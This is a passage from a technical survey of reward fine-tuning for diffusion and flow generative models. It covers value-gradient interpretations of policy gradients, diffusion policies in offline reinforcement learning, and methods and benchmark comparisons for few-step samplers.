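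It is surprising that a policy gradient fits this form, since it seems to involve no target. Write one step of the sampler as

x_{t+h} = κx_t + Ωs_θ(x_t) + σε,

where the schedule fixes κ, Ω and σ, and ε is standard Gaussian noise. A policy gradient with a KL penalty on the current step has the same gradient as the loss

(αΩ²/2σ²)|s_θ(x_t) − (s_base(x_t) + σr(x_1)ε/(αΩ))|².

Expanding the square confirms this. The term in |s_θ − s_base|² is α times the step's KL divergence. The gradient of the cross term is −r(x_1)∇log p_θ(x_{t+h}|x_t), the usual policy-gradient term. The remaining term doesn't depend on θ.

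So the policy gradient trains the network to predict the reward times the noise. A single target of this kind is nearly useless, because ε points in a random direction. On average, however, noise that pushes the sample somewhere better comes with a higher reward. Stein's identity, a standard fact about Gaussian noise, makes this precise:

E[r(x_1)ε] = σE[∇V(x_{t+h})],

where V is the expected reward from the next state. The average target therefore contains a value gradient, although no part of the method computes one.

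Lee and colleagues call this a zeroth-order estimate, because it uses only the reward's value. A first-order estimate uses the reward's gradient, and replaces r(x_1)ε with σ∇r. Methods differ in where they take this gradient:

- DRaFT generates the finished sample and backpropagates its reward through the later steps. In practice it usually does this for only the last few steps, which amounts to setting Ψ_t to zero at all earlier ones.
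- SQDF takes one random step and differentiates the reward of the clean sample predicted from there.
- VGG-Flow, which *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) introduced, matches the change in velocity to a value gradient estimated from the clean prediction at x_t.
- Adjoint Matching uses the adjoint state.

VARD isn't among the methods that Lee and colleagues analyse, but the same algebra applies to it, with Ψ_t = ∇V_φ(x_{t+h})/(2ηΩ).

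The unification is not exact when the sampler isn't memoryless. Lee and colleagues treat ∇V_t(x_t)/α as equal to σ²/(αΩ) times the average value gradient at the next state. For small steps, the two agree only if σ² = Ω, which is the condition for the memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues. With half the memoryless noise variance, the second expression is two thirds of the first. Methods with other schedules therefore use a rescaled value gradient, in addition to any weight their designers chose.

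### Bias and variance at different noise levels

A one-dimensional example shows why the reward's gradient is useful. Let the last step be x_1 = μ + σε and the reward r(x) = x, whose gradient is 1. The first-order estimate is always 1. The zeroth-order estimate, r(x_1)ε/σ, is also 1 on average, but its variance is μ²/σ² + 2, which is 102 for μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Subtracting the average reward first reduces the variance to 2.

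The noise still depends on t after this correction. For rewards with a variance of about one, Lee and colleagues estimate the variance of Ψ_t as about (σ/(αΩ))²/K, where K is the number of continuations the sampler draws from x_t. For the memoryless schedule with ten steps and α = 1, this is about 0.6/K at t = 0.1, 5/K at t = 0.5 and 45/K at t = 0.9. Equal precision would require about 80 times as many continuations at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1.

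First-order estimates based on the clean prediction, by contrast, vary little but are most biased early in sampling. The hand-chosen weights in existing methods largely follow this pattern. First-order methods tend to reduce the influence of early steps, and improved zeroth-order methods reduce that of late steps. Kang and colleagues justify SQDF's discount partly on the grounds that early steps have little effect on the final image. Lee and colleagues object that early steps often determine what an image contains, and interpret the discount as protection against a bad estimate.

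They measured the errors on a mixture of three Gaussians in the plane, where the correct value gradient can be computed from a formula. The one-step first-order estimate was severely biased at high noise, and the zeroth-order estimate from full runs needed many more samples. With a limited budget, looking only partway ahead could beat the unbiased estimate. The reward was linear, so scoring the average endpoint should give the correct expected reward. The bias therefore probably comes from the difference between the expected reward and the soft value, and a non-linear reward could make it worse.

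### Correction networks and a cheaper design

Some first-order methods try to learn a correction to the shortcut. VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB, a GFlowNet-based method, add the output of a small network to the gradient of r(x̂_1). If the network learned the correction exactly, the estimate would be unbiased.

Lee and colleagues found that these networks contribute almost nothing. Their outputs were tiny compared with the reward's gradient throughout sampling, and removing the networks shortened training while leaving the trade-off between reward and diversity about the same. This is probably because training gives the network a clear target of zero at finished samples but only weak guidance before then, so it learns to output nearly zero everywhere. In one comparison, the full version of VGG-Flow achieved a slightly better balance between reward and distance from the base model, but it needed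 about twice the GPU memory. The finding doesn't extend to critics like VARD's, which learn directly from rewards at every noise level.

Lee and colleagues then redesigned several methods to put the computation where it helps most. One was TempFlow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that follows an ODE path, adds noise at one step to create several branches, and finishes each branch without further noise, so any differences in reward between the branches come from that step. The original method uses six branches at every step. For GenEval, which tests whether images show the right objects, colours, numbers and positions, the redesign uses 6, 6, 8 and 10 branches at the first four steps and none afterwards, because late steps give noisier estimates and have little effect on which objects appear.

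The redesign raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.97, matching the published score for TempFlow-GRPO in an estimated fifth of the training time. The saving is approximate because Lee and colleagues didn't rerun TempFlow-GRPO. They took its learning curve from a published figure, estimated its time per step and left out the time spent computing rewards. The score from PickScore, a model of human preferences that wasn't used in training, fell slightly from 22.67 to 22.28.

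For first-order methods, the new approach replaces the gradient at the predicted clean sample with the gradient at the finished image. It applies this gradient directly to the intermediate state, without backpropagating through the steps between, and gives early steps more weight. Rewards rose faster, and the trade-off between reward and distance from the base model remained competitive. The new estimate is still biased. In the two-point example with r = 2x², it averages 0.79 at x = 0.1 and t = 0.5, while the shortcut gives 1.52 and the correct value is 0.

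### Methods outside the unification

DiffusionNFT (2025) resembles this scheme but doesn't fit it exactly. It generates samples, adds noise to them and trains the velocity on the noisy samples. Training pulls the model toward good samples and away from bad ones, while another term keeps it near its previous version. This is a form of reward-weighted regression and doesn't add a value gradient to the base score. AC-Flow's main loss has a similar form.

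Lee and colleagues also exclude offline preference methods such as Diffusion-DPO. These methods learn from stored pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other, so they have no reward to score new samples.

Soft Q-learning is a more important exception, because it aims at the soft value. Most of the policy-gradient methods in the scheme use the final reward in Ψ_t and penalise the KL divergence of the current step separately. They therefore ignore the effect of a move on later penalties, the same omission as in DPOK. To estimate the soft value's gradient, they would have to replace r(x_1) with

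r(x_1) − α × (the sum of the KL divergences of all later steps).

Lee and colleagues prove that this replacement works for the optimal sampler and leave the question of when it matters in practice to future work.

### Learning a value without a critic

Like Adjoint Matching, other methods without a critic can store a value gradient in the difference between the fine-tuned and base models. Their regression averages noisy gradient estimates, just as a critic averages rewards. If training converges with an accurate estimate of the soft value's gradient and no extra weights, then α(s_θ − s_base) equals ∇V_t, which determines the value at each time up to a constant.

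Most of the methods here don't meet these conditions, so the difference between the two models means something else. If a method ignores later KL penalties, the difference reflects the expected reward under the fine-tuned sampler. Weights can distort this difference further. For example, VGG-Flow multiplies its estimated gradient by t², so halfway through sampling the model learns only a quarter of it. DRaFT skips early steps, so it learns nothing about value there.

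Without a KL penalty, the regression has no finite target and so no fixed end point. As α approaches zero, Ψ_t grows without limit while C(t) shrinks, so the update stays finite. DDPO's updates still follow estimated value gradients, but the model they produce depends on when training stops.

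## 2022–2026: generative models as policies in value-based reinforcement learning

A robot can often do a job in several ways, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. A policy that samples actions from a single Gaussian covers both by putting much of its probability between them, where the obstacle is. Since 2022, researchers have therefore used diffusion and flow models as policies. These models turn random noise into an action, or a short sequence of actions, suited to the current situation. Improving such a policy is the same problem as reward fine-tuning, with a learned value function as the reward.

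### Two value functions

Let s be the state of the environment, such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it, and let a be an action. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the action value. Most of this work concerns offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset that some other policy, the behaviour policy π_β, collected. A generative model trained to imitate the dataset's actions approximates π_β and serves as the base model. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, maximise Q while keeping the KL divergence from π_β below a limit. For a suitable α, which may depend on s, the solution is

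π*(a|s) = π_β(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z(s),

the reward-tilted distribution with Q as the reward.

There are now two time scales, each with its own value function. The environment value Q(s, a) measures how good a finished action is, given what happens in the environment after it. The generation value measures how good a partly generated action x_t is, given the finished actions it could become. Its soft version is the soft value V_t with Q(s, a) in place of r. This soft value equals Q(s, a) for a finished action. At t = 0, with a memoryless sampler, it equals α log Z(s), the soft value of the environment state. If the actions −1 and +1 in the two-point example have Q-values of 0 and 1, the soft generation values are the same as before.

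Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Flow*, describe this as one decision process inside another, with Q as the final reward of the inner one. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains critics for both processes, whereas many other methods learn only Q. The inner critic uses Bellman updates across the denoising steps and includes the KL penalty at each step, so for a fixed Q its value at the optimum is the soft value.

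### Using Q at the finished action

Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) introduced Diffusion Q-learning in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The method minimises the ordinary denoising loss on the dataset's actions minus a multiple of E[Q(s, a)], where the policy generates a. The gradient of Q passes back through all five denoising steps. Diffusion Q-learning averaged 69.6 in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, compared with 63.0 for implicit Q-learning, a strong method with a Gaussian policy. On simulated locomotion tasks, Diffusion Q-learning scored 88.0 and implicit Q-learning 77.0.

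The denoising loss acts roughly like a KL penalty with its two arguments swapped. It penalises the policy for giving low probability to actions in the dataset, whereas the usual penalty discourages actions that are rare there. If the loss were exactly the negative log-likelihood, the two-point policy with α = 0.1 would choose +1 with probability 0.95, compared with above 0.999 for the tilted policy.

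Backpropagation through the sampler can also be unstable. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid it by training two policies. A flow model only imitates the dataset. A separate one-step network μ(s, z), where z is noise, minimises

−Q(s, μ(s, z)) + α|μ(s, z) − μ_β(s, z)|²,

where μ_β(s, z) is the action that the flow model produces from the same noise. The agent acts with the one-step network, and the critic's training targets use its actions too.

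The squared distance is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Flow Q-learning therefore moves actions instead of changing their probabilities, as tilting does. Let Q(a) = (1 + a)/2 in the two-point example, with α = 1. The best one-step policy shifts every action by 0.25 and produces −0.75 and 1.25 equally often, although neither is in the dataset. Tilting would only make +1 more common than −1. Moving actions helps when better ones lie just outside the data, but it relies on the critic's values for actions it wasn't trained on.

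In implicit diffusion Q-learning (IDQL), Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) leave the imitating policy unchanged, draw several candidate actions from it, and use the critic to choose one. Choosing with weights of exp(Q/α) would sample from the tilted policy, given enough candidates, but taking the candidate with the highest Q worked better. They train the critic only on actions in the dataset. One of the losses they considered gives the critic the soft state value α log Z(s), but training with it was unstable, and an asymmetric squared error worked better.

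Keeping the critic and the policy separate made IDQL easier to tune. When Hansen-Estruch and colleagues allowed only one hyperparameter to vary between groups of tasks, IDQL's total score over six AntMaze tasks fell from 475 to 439, while Diffusion Q-learning's fell from 419 to 216. But IDQL has to generate and score many candidates for every action it takes.

### Guiding half-generated actions

Another option is to change each denoising step directly. Psenka, Escontrela and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Diffusion Model Policy from Rewards via Q-Score Matching* (QSM), train the policy's score to match ∇_a Q(s, a)/α. Running noisy dynamics with this score for long enough would produce actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The behaviour policy doesn't appear in this target, so Li and Levine added an imitation loss when they tested QSM offline.

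QSM also evaluates the gradient of Q at noisy actions, a shortcut that Uehara and colleagues warned against for diffusion models in general. A critic trained only on finished actions can also be badly wrong on noisy ones. Doo and colleagues tried the shortcut in their own method and found that it helped on some tasks but was unreliable on others, including a humanoid maze and a football task.

The exact guidance is the gradient of the soft generation value. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to supply this gradient and prove that the network converges to the exact guidance given unlimited capacity and data. Li and Levine's method, QAM, applies Adjoint Matching with Q as the reward, so it needs no second critic. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses QAM to train a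 general-purpose robot policy across a fleet of robots.

For a fixed Q, QAM trained to convergence gives the tilted policy. However, its critic learns from the ordinary target R + γQ(s′, a′), which leaves out the KL penalties for later actions. The policy is therefore optimal for each environment state separately, but not necessarily when the penalty is summed over the whole task. DPOK similarly leaves out the KL penalties for later denoising steps.

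Q-Flow does train a second critic. Its generation value is

V(s, x_t, t) = Q(s, X_{t,1}(x_t)),

where X_{t,1} carries a half-generated action to its endpoint along the current policy's ODE. Only one endpoint is possible, so the soft value and the expected value are equal. Doo and colleagues mix dataset actions with noise to get x_t, run the policy from there to the end and train the second critic to predict Q at the endpoint. They then train the velocity on the usual flow-matching target, x_1 − x_0, plus a constant times ∇V. A method called RQL, which *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) compares with Q-Flow, instead gets its intermediate states by running the flow backwards from dataset actions.

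Q-Flow's update doesn't generally produce the tilted policy. In the two-point example, an exact Q-Flow value is flat on both sides of zero, so it gives no guidance where the soft value does. The problem may be milder in practice, because real tasks usually have a continuous range of good and bad actions and a neural network smooths out jumps in value.

### Benchmark results

Doo and colleagues compared these methods on OGBench, a collection of simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Each column below averages scores over 50 tasks. The harder setting uses ensembles of critics, some sparser rewards and, for the manipulation tasks, policies that produce several actions at once. The scores for the competing methods come from earlier papers.

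| Method | Use of Q | Standard setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | Trains a Gaussian policy | 31.0 | 39.1 |
| FAWAC | Weights the imitation loss | 16.0 | – |
| FBRAC | Backpropagates through the flow | 28.6 | 10.0 |
| IFQL | Chooses among candidates, as in IDQL | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Flow Q-learning | Trains a one-step policy | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| QSM | Matches the score to Q's gradient | – | 41.3 |
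| QAM | Uses Adjoint Matching | – | 43.1 |
| Q-Flow | Values half-generated actions | 54.4 | 47.5 |

Flow Q-learning, FBRAC and FAWAC share their code and network design in the standard setting, so the large differences between them come from how they use Q. Q-Flow had the best average in both settings, but the ranking varied by task. In the harder setting, it beat QAM 41 to 15 on a giant maze but lost to it 38 to 64 on a task with two cubes. The Gaussian policy also beat several generative ones in that setting.

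A method can have the right optimum in theory and still score poorly. In the harder setting, Li and Levine report scores of 44 for QAM and 8 for FAWAC, although both aim at the tilted policy. FAWAC uses the critic's values but not its gradient. QAM scored 35 when they ran it with the full adjoint, which has the same optimum as the lean version and is equivalent to backpropagating through the stochastic sampler.

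### Credit for single denoising steps

A generation value can also help a policy-gradient method. DPPO, which applies the DDPO approach to robots, scores each action at the environment level and gives all its denoising steps the same credit, apart from a fixed weight for each step's position. Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, add a critic for half-generated actions,

V_t(s, x) = E[Q(s, a) | x_t = x],

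where the average is over the current policy's continuations. There is no KL penalty in this value, so it is an expected value and not a soft one. The credit for a denoising step is the change in value from x_t to x_{t+h}, and DIA adds it to the environment-level credit.

Sohal and colleagues prove that, with exact values, both kinds of credit give the same average policy gradient. Adding the two therefore only rescales that gradient, so any benefit must come from other effects, such as less noisy estimates or the absence of DPPO's fixed weights.

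The benefit was clearest on long tasks. On a task in which two robot arms move an object between them, DIA had a return of 438.5 and DPPO 356.1, but their success rates were 91 and 90 per cent, so DIA's policy was mainly faster. In a kitchen task where no demonstration contained the complete sequence of four subtasks, DIA completed all four in 69 per cent of attempts, and DPPO never did.

They also tried merging the two time scales into a single decision process with one critic. On the two-arm task, the training reward was 235, against 375 for DIA and 318 for DPPO. The merged critic has to predict rewards from a half-generated action, although those rewards also depend on the random noise used to generate every later action, and it has to pass rewards back through many more steps.

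### A reward that changes during training

Most image fine-tuning keeps the reward model fixed. Here the critic and the policy train together, and the critic's targets usually depend on the policy's actions. If the critic overestimates an action, the policy chooses it more often, and the target R + γQ(s′, a′) passes the error on to earlier states.

Suppose the critic's errors are Gaussian across actions, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and independent of the true values. Tilting by exp(Q/α) then raises the average error of the chosen actions to σ²/α, which is 0.1 when σ = α = 0.1. An imperfect image reward has the same effect, but only once per image. If a critic makes new errors of this size at every step and γ = 0.99, bootstrapping raises the overestimate to 9.9.

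In offline learning, no new experience corrects such errors. Wang and colleagues limit them by using the lower of two critics' predictions in the target. Li and Levine train ten critics and in most tasks subtract half the standard deviation of their predictions from the average. They also limit the size of gradients during training, because QAM depends on the critic's gradient and can become unstable when that gradient is poorly behaved. In IDQL's experiments, drawing more candidates from a simple network that often generated outlying actions made performance worse, probably because it gave the critic more chances to overestimate one.

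Once the agent can act in the environment, its errors also affect the data it collects. If it tries an action the critic overrates, the outcome can correct the critic, but it may never try an action the critic underrates. Q-Flow has another problem, which is that the endpoint of each half-generated action moves as the policy changes. Doo and colleagues reduce this problem with a slowly updated copy of Q, but still list the moving target as a limitation. In online training on five tasks, Q-Flow still improved on Flow Q-learning by an average of 23 percentage points.

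## 2024–2026: reinforcement learning applied to few-step samplers

With a 40-step sampler, generating samples takes up most of the training time in reward fine-tuning. Samplers that take one to eight steps are much faster. But most of the image fine-tuning methods described so far assume small steps, so researchers had to adapt them, first to consistency models and then to flow maps.

### What long steps break

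A policy gradient such as DDPO's needs a probability density for each step, which a flow map's deterministic jumps don't have. Adding Gaussian noise after each jump would provide a density, but it would also make the variance of the states too large. For example, if the data are standard Gaussian, intermediate states at t = 0.5 should have a variance of 0.5. Noise of variance 0.1 raises this to 0.6, so the next jump starts from a different distribution of states than in training.

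An SDE's score term corrects for this, and over a small step the result is close to Gaussian. *Flow-Map GRPO* proves that no general formula expresses a long SDE step as a function of the flow map plus independent Gaussian noise. In the two-point example, the exact SDE step from t = 0.5 to t = 1 always lands on −1 or +1, which no Gaussian step does.

Flow maps also predict a different quantity from the instantaneous velocity that many objectives train. At x = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the velocity points to the average endpoint, 0.20, while the flow map jumps to +1. A denoising loss on this jump, even a reward-weighted one, pulls it towards the average endpoint, which is blurred in images.

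A four-step sampler has only three intermediate states that could receive separate credit. *Know Your Step* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward signals in existing methods for flow models as sparse and imprecise, and proposes advantages that account for the step. For one-step generators, methods such as *Variational Flow Maps* (2026) learn to choose the starting noise.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, tested a KL-penalised policy gradient and Adjoint Matching on a MeanFlow model of eight Gaussian clusters. Both methods became much worse at reaching the reward-tilted distribution when the sampler took few steps. To run either method, the researchers had to treat the model's average velocity as instantaneous and add noise at every step, so the test measures the effect of ignoring the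 difference between the two velocities. Their own method needs only samples, not step probabilities or a value function.

### Consistency models as short decision processes

Multi-step consistency sampling already adds new noise ξ between steps. With f(x_t) for the predicted finished sample, a step to a later time t′ gives

x_{t′} = t′f(x_t) + (1 − t′)ξ.

The step is Gaussian with mean t′f(x_t) and standard deviation 1 − t′, so policy gradients apply to it directly. Reinforcement Learning for Consistency Models (RLCM; Oertell et al., 2024) uses them, treating the few noisy steps as a decision process with a reward at the end and learning no value function. Training was faster than DDPO-style fine-tuning of a diffusion model, and the resulting model could generate good images in as few as two steps.

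Stepwise Diffusion Policy Optimization (SDPO), from later in 2024, compares two samples at every step. It computes a reward for the image that the model predicts for each sample and trains on the difference. SDPO therefore estimates values without learning a value function. Like the version of SQDF that uses a consistency model, it scores only one of the possible final images if the remaining steps add noise.

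### Learning a reward for each step

In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a network to score intermediate states, which brings their method closer to value-based reinforcement learning than the others in this section. They start from a four-step model that follows a deterministic path and define the reward of an intermediate state as the expected reward of its endpoints, E[r(x_1)|x_t]. On a deterministic path this expectation equals the soft value, as in Q-Flow, and scoring one finished image gives the value of every state that led to it.

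The final reward of a stochastic path is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the expected reward from each state on the path, although Luo and colleagues say that assigning it to every state introduces bias. In the two-point example with rewards of 0 and 1, the estimate's variance at x = 0.1 and t = 0.5 is 0.24 under the memoryless SDE and zero under the ODE. TDM-R1 did learn more slowly and end with lower scores when it used stochastic sampling.

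Each round of training has three main steps:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt and score them.
2. Train a surrogate reward to prefer the intermediate states that led to above-average images, with more weight on images far from the average.
3. Update the generator to raise the surrogate reward at each of its steps, with a KL penalty towards the teacher, the many-step model from which the few-step one was distilled.

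The surrogate is a diffusion model that scores a state as a constant times the average log ratio between its own step probabilities and those of a reference model. This reverses the usual relationship, in which an optimal policy's log ratios give differences in value.

The surrogate learns to rank states, but its scale isn't fixed, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between its scores for better and worse states grows, whatever the true difference in reward. The scale can also drift during training because the reference is a slowly updated copy of the surrogate. The generator's KL penalty therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed α, and the method has no known tilted distribution as its target.

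TDM-R1 raised the GenEval score of a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.61 to 0.92 without using the reward's gradient. The original model scores 0.63 with 80 network evaluations, and the best fine-tuned 80-evaluation model in the comparison scores 0.97. The four-step model's ImageReward score, which training didn't use, rose from 0.99 to 1.11. When Luo and colleagues instead added a standard diffusion fine-tuning loss to the few-step model's own loss, the images became blurry and scores fell later in training. Freezing the surrogate reward also gave worse results than training it alongside the generator.

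### Matching a reward-tilted teacher

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, combine fine-tuning with distillation, which trains a few-step generator to reproduce a many-step teacher's outputs. Their method, RTDMD, minimises the generator's KL divergence from the teacher's reward-tilted distribution. This objective is the standard fine-tuning objective with the teacher as the base model, so it splits into one term that matches the teacher and another that increases the reward. Both terms apply only to finished outputs, so the objective has the right optimum without a memoryless schedule.

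In practice, the matching term compares noisy versions of the two distributions, using the difference between the teacher's score and the score of an auxiliary network that tracks the generator. Noise makes the distributions more alike, which weakens the penalty. For standard Gaussian data with r(x) = x and α = 1, the tilted distribution has mean 1. Averaging the KL divergence evenly over all noise levels halves the penalty and moves the optimum to mean 2. A different α would fix this example, but in general the optimum is no longer a tilted distribution.

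RTDMD's sampler takes three noisy steps and then a deterministic one. For the noisy steps, Huang and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that generates several images for the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each image's reward. For the last step, they backpropagate the reward's gradient. The method learns no value function, and its auxiliary network predicts the score function of the image distribution, not rewards. They report that a four-step model with 4 billion parameters beat a 50-step model with 9 billion on most of their benchmarks.

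*Reward-Aligning Few-Step Flow Models with Integrated Regularizers* (2026) also penalises differences at many noise levels, but trains a single flow map without a separate score network. It scores the map's outputs, mixes them with noise, and keeps the resulting intermediate distributions close to the base model's. The reward is again computed on finished samples, and the method trains no value network.

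### Making a flow map stochastic

*Flow-Map GRPO* adds noise to a deterministic flow map without changing the distribution of its intermediate states. After jumping to time t, the sampler continues to a later time τ, called the anchor. It then draws a new state at t from the distribution of x_t given x_τ. If the flow map is accurate, the new states have the correct distribution.

With the anchor at the finished sample (τ = 1), this gives x_t = t x_1 + (1 − t)ξ, the same mixing as in consistency sampling. With the anchor just after t, the result is a small Gaussian perturbation with a correction to its mean. At full strength, its noise follows the memoryless schedule, but only over one hundredth of the jump. For a jump from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.6 when the anchor is at the finished sample.

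Anchors in between are harder because x_τ still contains information about the original noise. Drawing entirely new noise ignores this information. When the researchers drew entirely new noise anyway, text accuracy improved only slightly and all five other image scores fell.

The two-point example shows how the endpoint anchor helps. Suppose a two-step sampler resamples at t = 0.5. From any positive starting noise, the flow map predicts +1, so the new state is 0.5 + 0.5ξ. This state is negative in 16 per cent of draws, and the last jump then ends at −1. The sampler can therefore reach both outcomes from the same starting noise, and a policy gradient can use the difference between their rewards.

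Long steps still limit what the sampler can learn. The table gives the probability of +1 at the optimum when the reward is 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, changes to the noisy step are penalised with α = 1, and the last jump is kept fixed.

| Target or sampler | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|
| Reward-tilted distribution | 0.73 |
| Noisy step can take any form | 0.64 |
| Noisy step stays Gaussian with the same variance | 0.57 |

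The first drop is the initial value function bias, which arises because the starting noise stays fixed. The second arises because the sampler can only shift its Gaussian, while the optimal step multiplies the original density by exp(V/α). Since the value V jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, the optimal density is a Gaussian with one side raised. With small steps, a shift along the value gradient is enough, but this simplification does not hold for few-step samplers.

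*Flow-Map GRPO* trains without a KL penalty, so none of these optima is its target. It uses group-relative rewards and doesn't learn a value function. It improved text accuracy, PickScore and GenEval on flow-map and consistency models derived from FLUX, an open text-to-image model. Training used five sampling steps, and the trained models could generate with 3 to 16.

### One target for every number of steps

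Tang, Xie and Lin (2026), in *MeanFlowAdvantage*, train the average velocity on a deterministic sampler's own outputs. They score several images for each prompt and convert each reward into an advantage A, which is positive for above-average images and clipped to between −1 and 1. They then mix each image x_1 with new noise x_0 to make x_s, choose a later time t, and minimise

(1 − s)² [A|v_{s,t} − u|² + γ|v_{s,t} − v_old|² + λ|v_{s,t} − v_base|²].

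Here v_old comes from the network that generated the images. The MeanFlow target is u = (x_1 − x_0) + (t − s)d, where d is the rate at which v_old changes in the direction x_1 − x_0. When A is negative, it pushes the velocity away from the image's target. Setting γ = 1.1 keeps the total weight positive.

Under idealised conditions and with λ = 0, this is ordinary MeanFlow training on a reweighted distribution,

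q(x) = π_old(x) (γ + A(x))/(γ + Ā),

where π_old is the distribution of generated images and Ā is the average advantage. The weight is linear in A, unlike the exponential weight in the tilted distribution. In the two-point example, one exact update raises the probability of +1 from 0.5 to 0.95. If the advantages stayed the same, n updates would multiply the original probabilities by (1 + A/γ)^n, up to normalisation. For small A this is about exp(nA/γ), so the effective α keeps falling as training continues. Only the λ term holds the model near the base.

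No network learns a value here, but the update contains one. For instantaneous velocities, the change at the exact minimum, again with λ = 0, works out as

((1 − s)/s) ∇log(γ + E[A|x_s]).

This is the correction Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derived for the memoryless schedule, with α = 1 and the soft value computed for a different reward, log(γ + A). MeanFlowNFT, a related method that adapts DiffusionNFT to average velocities, moves in the same direction but follows the gradient of the expected advantage, without the logarithm.

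Tang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the sampler draws exactly from q with any number of steps. Let b^q be the instantaneous velocity that flow matching would learn from q. The trained average velocity v_{s,t} must satisfy the MeanFlow identity from the first section, with b^q in place of b, along every path of b^q and for every s < t. The paths must also be unique, and v_{s,t} must be smooth and stay bounded as the interval shrinks. Then, along a path, (t − s)v_{s,t}(x_s) changes at rate −b^q_s and reaches zero at s = t, so it equals x_t − x_s. A single jump or any chain of jumps therefore lands on the correct path.

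Deriving this condition from the training loss requires exact derivatives, a network that can represent any function, and an old network that already meets the corresponding condition on its own samples. Tang and colleagues instead approximate the derivatives with finite differences and train a small adapter. For two-point data, no continuous network can satisfy the condition, because the map must switch from −1 to +1 at a single point. The theorem also gives no error bound for a network that satisfies it approximately.

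The trained image model was far from exact. The relative distance between the results of one direct jump and two shorter jumps was 0.40, and it rose to 0.76 with 32 jumps. ImageReward rose from 0.49 with one step to 1.38 with two, then changed little, reaching 1.45 with four and 1.49 with 32. Different numbers of steps can turn the same noise into different images with similar average scores, so stable scores don't show that the sampler draws from q.

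The theorem correctly suggests that training on instantaneous velocities alone is not enough, because it leaves the longer jumps unconstrained. A run trained this way collapsed after about 670 updates. But when every image had A = 1, training collapsed within 20 updates, even though the analysis predicts no change because all images get the same weight.

With four sampling steps, MeanFlowAdvantage beat MeanFlowNFT on all eight reported measures, although its ImageReward score was only slightly higher (1.451 versus 1.446). TDM-R1, which uses a learned surrogate reward, scored 1.444 in the same evaluation. The surrogate therefore gave no clear advantage there, but the comparison didn't control for differences in how the methods were trained.

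### Seven methods under common conditions

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison of seven methods, implementing them in shared code and starting them all from the same four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It rewrites each method as one term that keeps the model near its previous predictions and another that moves them according to the reward. None of the seven learns a value function, so the comparison doesn't test whether one would help.

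Some methods recover the instantaneous velocity from the flow map through the MeanFlow identity, while the two DMD methods use an auxiliary network. The table shows results after 400 training iterations with the sum of CLIPScore, HPS v2 and PickScore as the reward. Neither ImageReward nor GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, was used in training.

| Method | Use of the reward | Training reward | ImageReward | GenEval2 | Hours |
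|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 1.450 | 1.113 | 0.363 | – |
| FewStepGRPO | Policy gradient on noisy steps | 1.461 | 1.193 | 0.379 | 47.0 |
| MeanFlowAWM | Weights a regression loss | 1.477 | 1.265 | 0.363 | 47.2 |
| DMDAWM | Weights a regression loss | 1.498 | 1.272 | 0.353 | 33.8 |
| MeanFlowNFT | Contrasts good and bad samples | 1.509 | 1.385 | 0.407 | 48.3 |
| DMDNFT | Contrasts good and bad samples | 1.519 | 1.343 | 0.412 | 36.2 |
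| FewStepOPSD | Follows the gradient up and down | 1.641 | 1.476 | 0.463 | 29.8 |
| ReFL | Follows the gradient up | 1.623 | 1.469 | 0.452 | 24.3 |

Lin and colleagues ran each method once and regard GenEval2 differences below about 0.03 as too small to interpret. The two methods that use the reward's gradient, FewStepOPSD and ReFL, scored highest on training reward, ImageReward and GenEval2, and took the least time. However, their scores on two other measures peaked within 100 iterations and then fell while the training reward kept rising, which suggests that they had begun to exploit flaws in the reward.

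To test whether the adaptation matters, Lin and colleagues also ran three original objectives, simply replacing the instantaneous velocity with the average velocity. All three reached a lower best GenEval2 score than the adapted versions. DiffusionNFT scored 0.399 against MeanFlowNFT's 0.411, a difference within the margin of error, but its training reward fell to 1.440 while MeanFlowNFT's rose to 1.509.

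When the reward was the accuracy of text in the image, no gradient was available. MeanFlowNFT was the first to reach 85 per cent accuracy, after 100 iterations. DMDAWM reached 94 per cent after 200 iterations, but its ImageReward fell from 1.23 to 0.09.

The advantage of reward gradients disappeared on video. Both gradient methods ended slightly below the starting model's reward of 16.54, while DMDNFT reached 17.93. Two of the four reward terms had no gradient, and Lin and colleagues computed the other two from only 21 of the 81 frames because of memory limits. However, DMDNFT scored lowest of all seven methods on VBench, a separate test of video quality.

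Lin and colleagues also sampled the fine-tuned image models with 8, 16 and 32 steps. Average scores were not systematically higher than with four steps, although many individual images looked better with 8 or 16. On some prompts that asked for text, 32 steps left little in the image except lettering. Both the improvements and the failures come from errors in the learned map.

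## 2025–2026: one-step generators and the value of the initial noise

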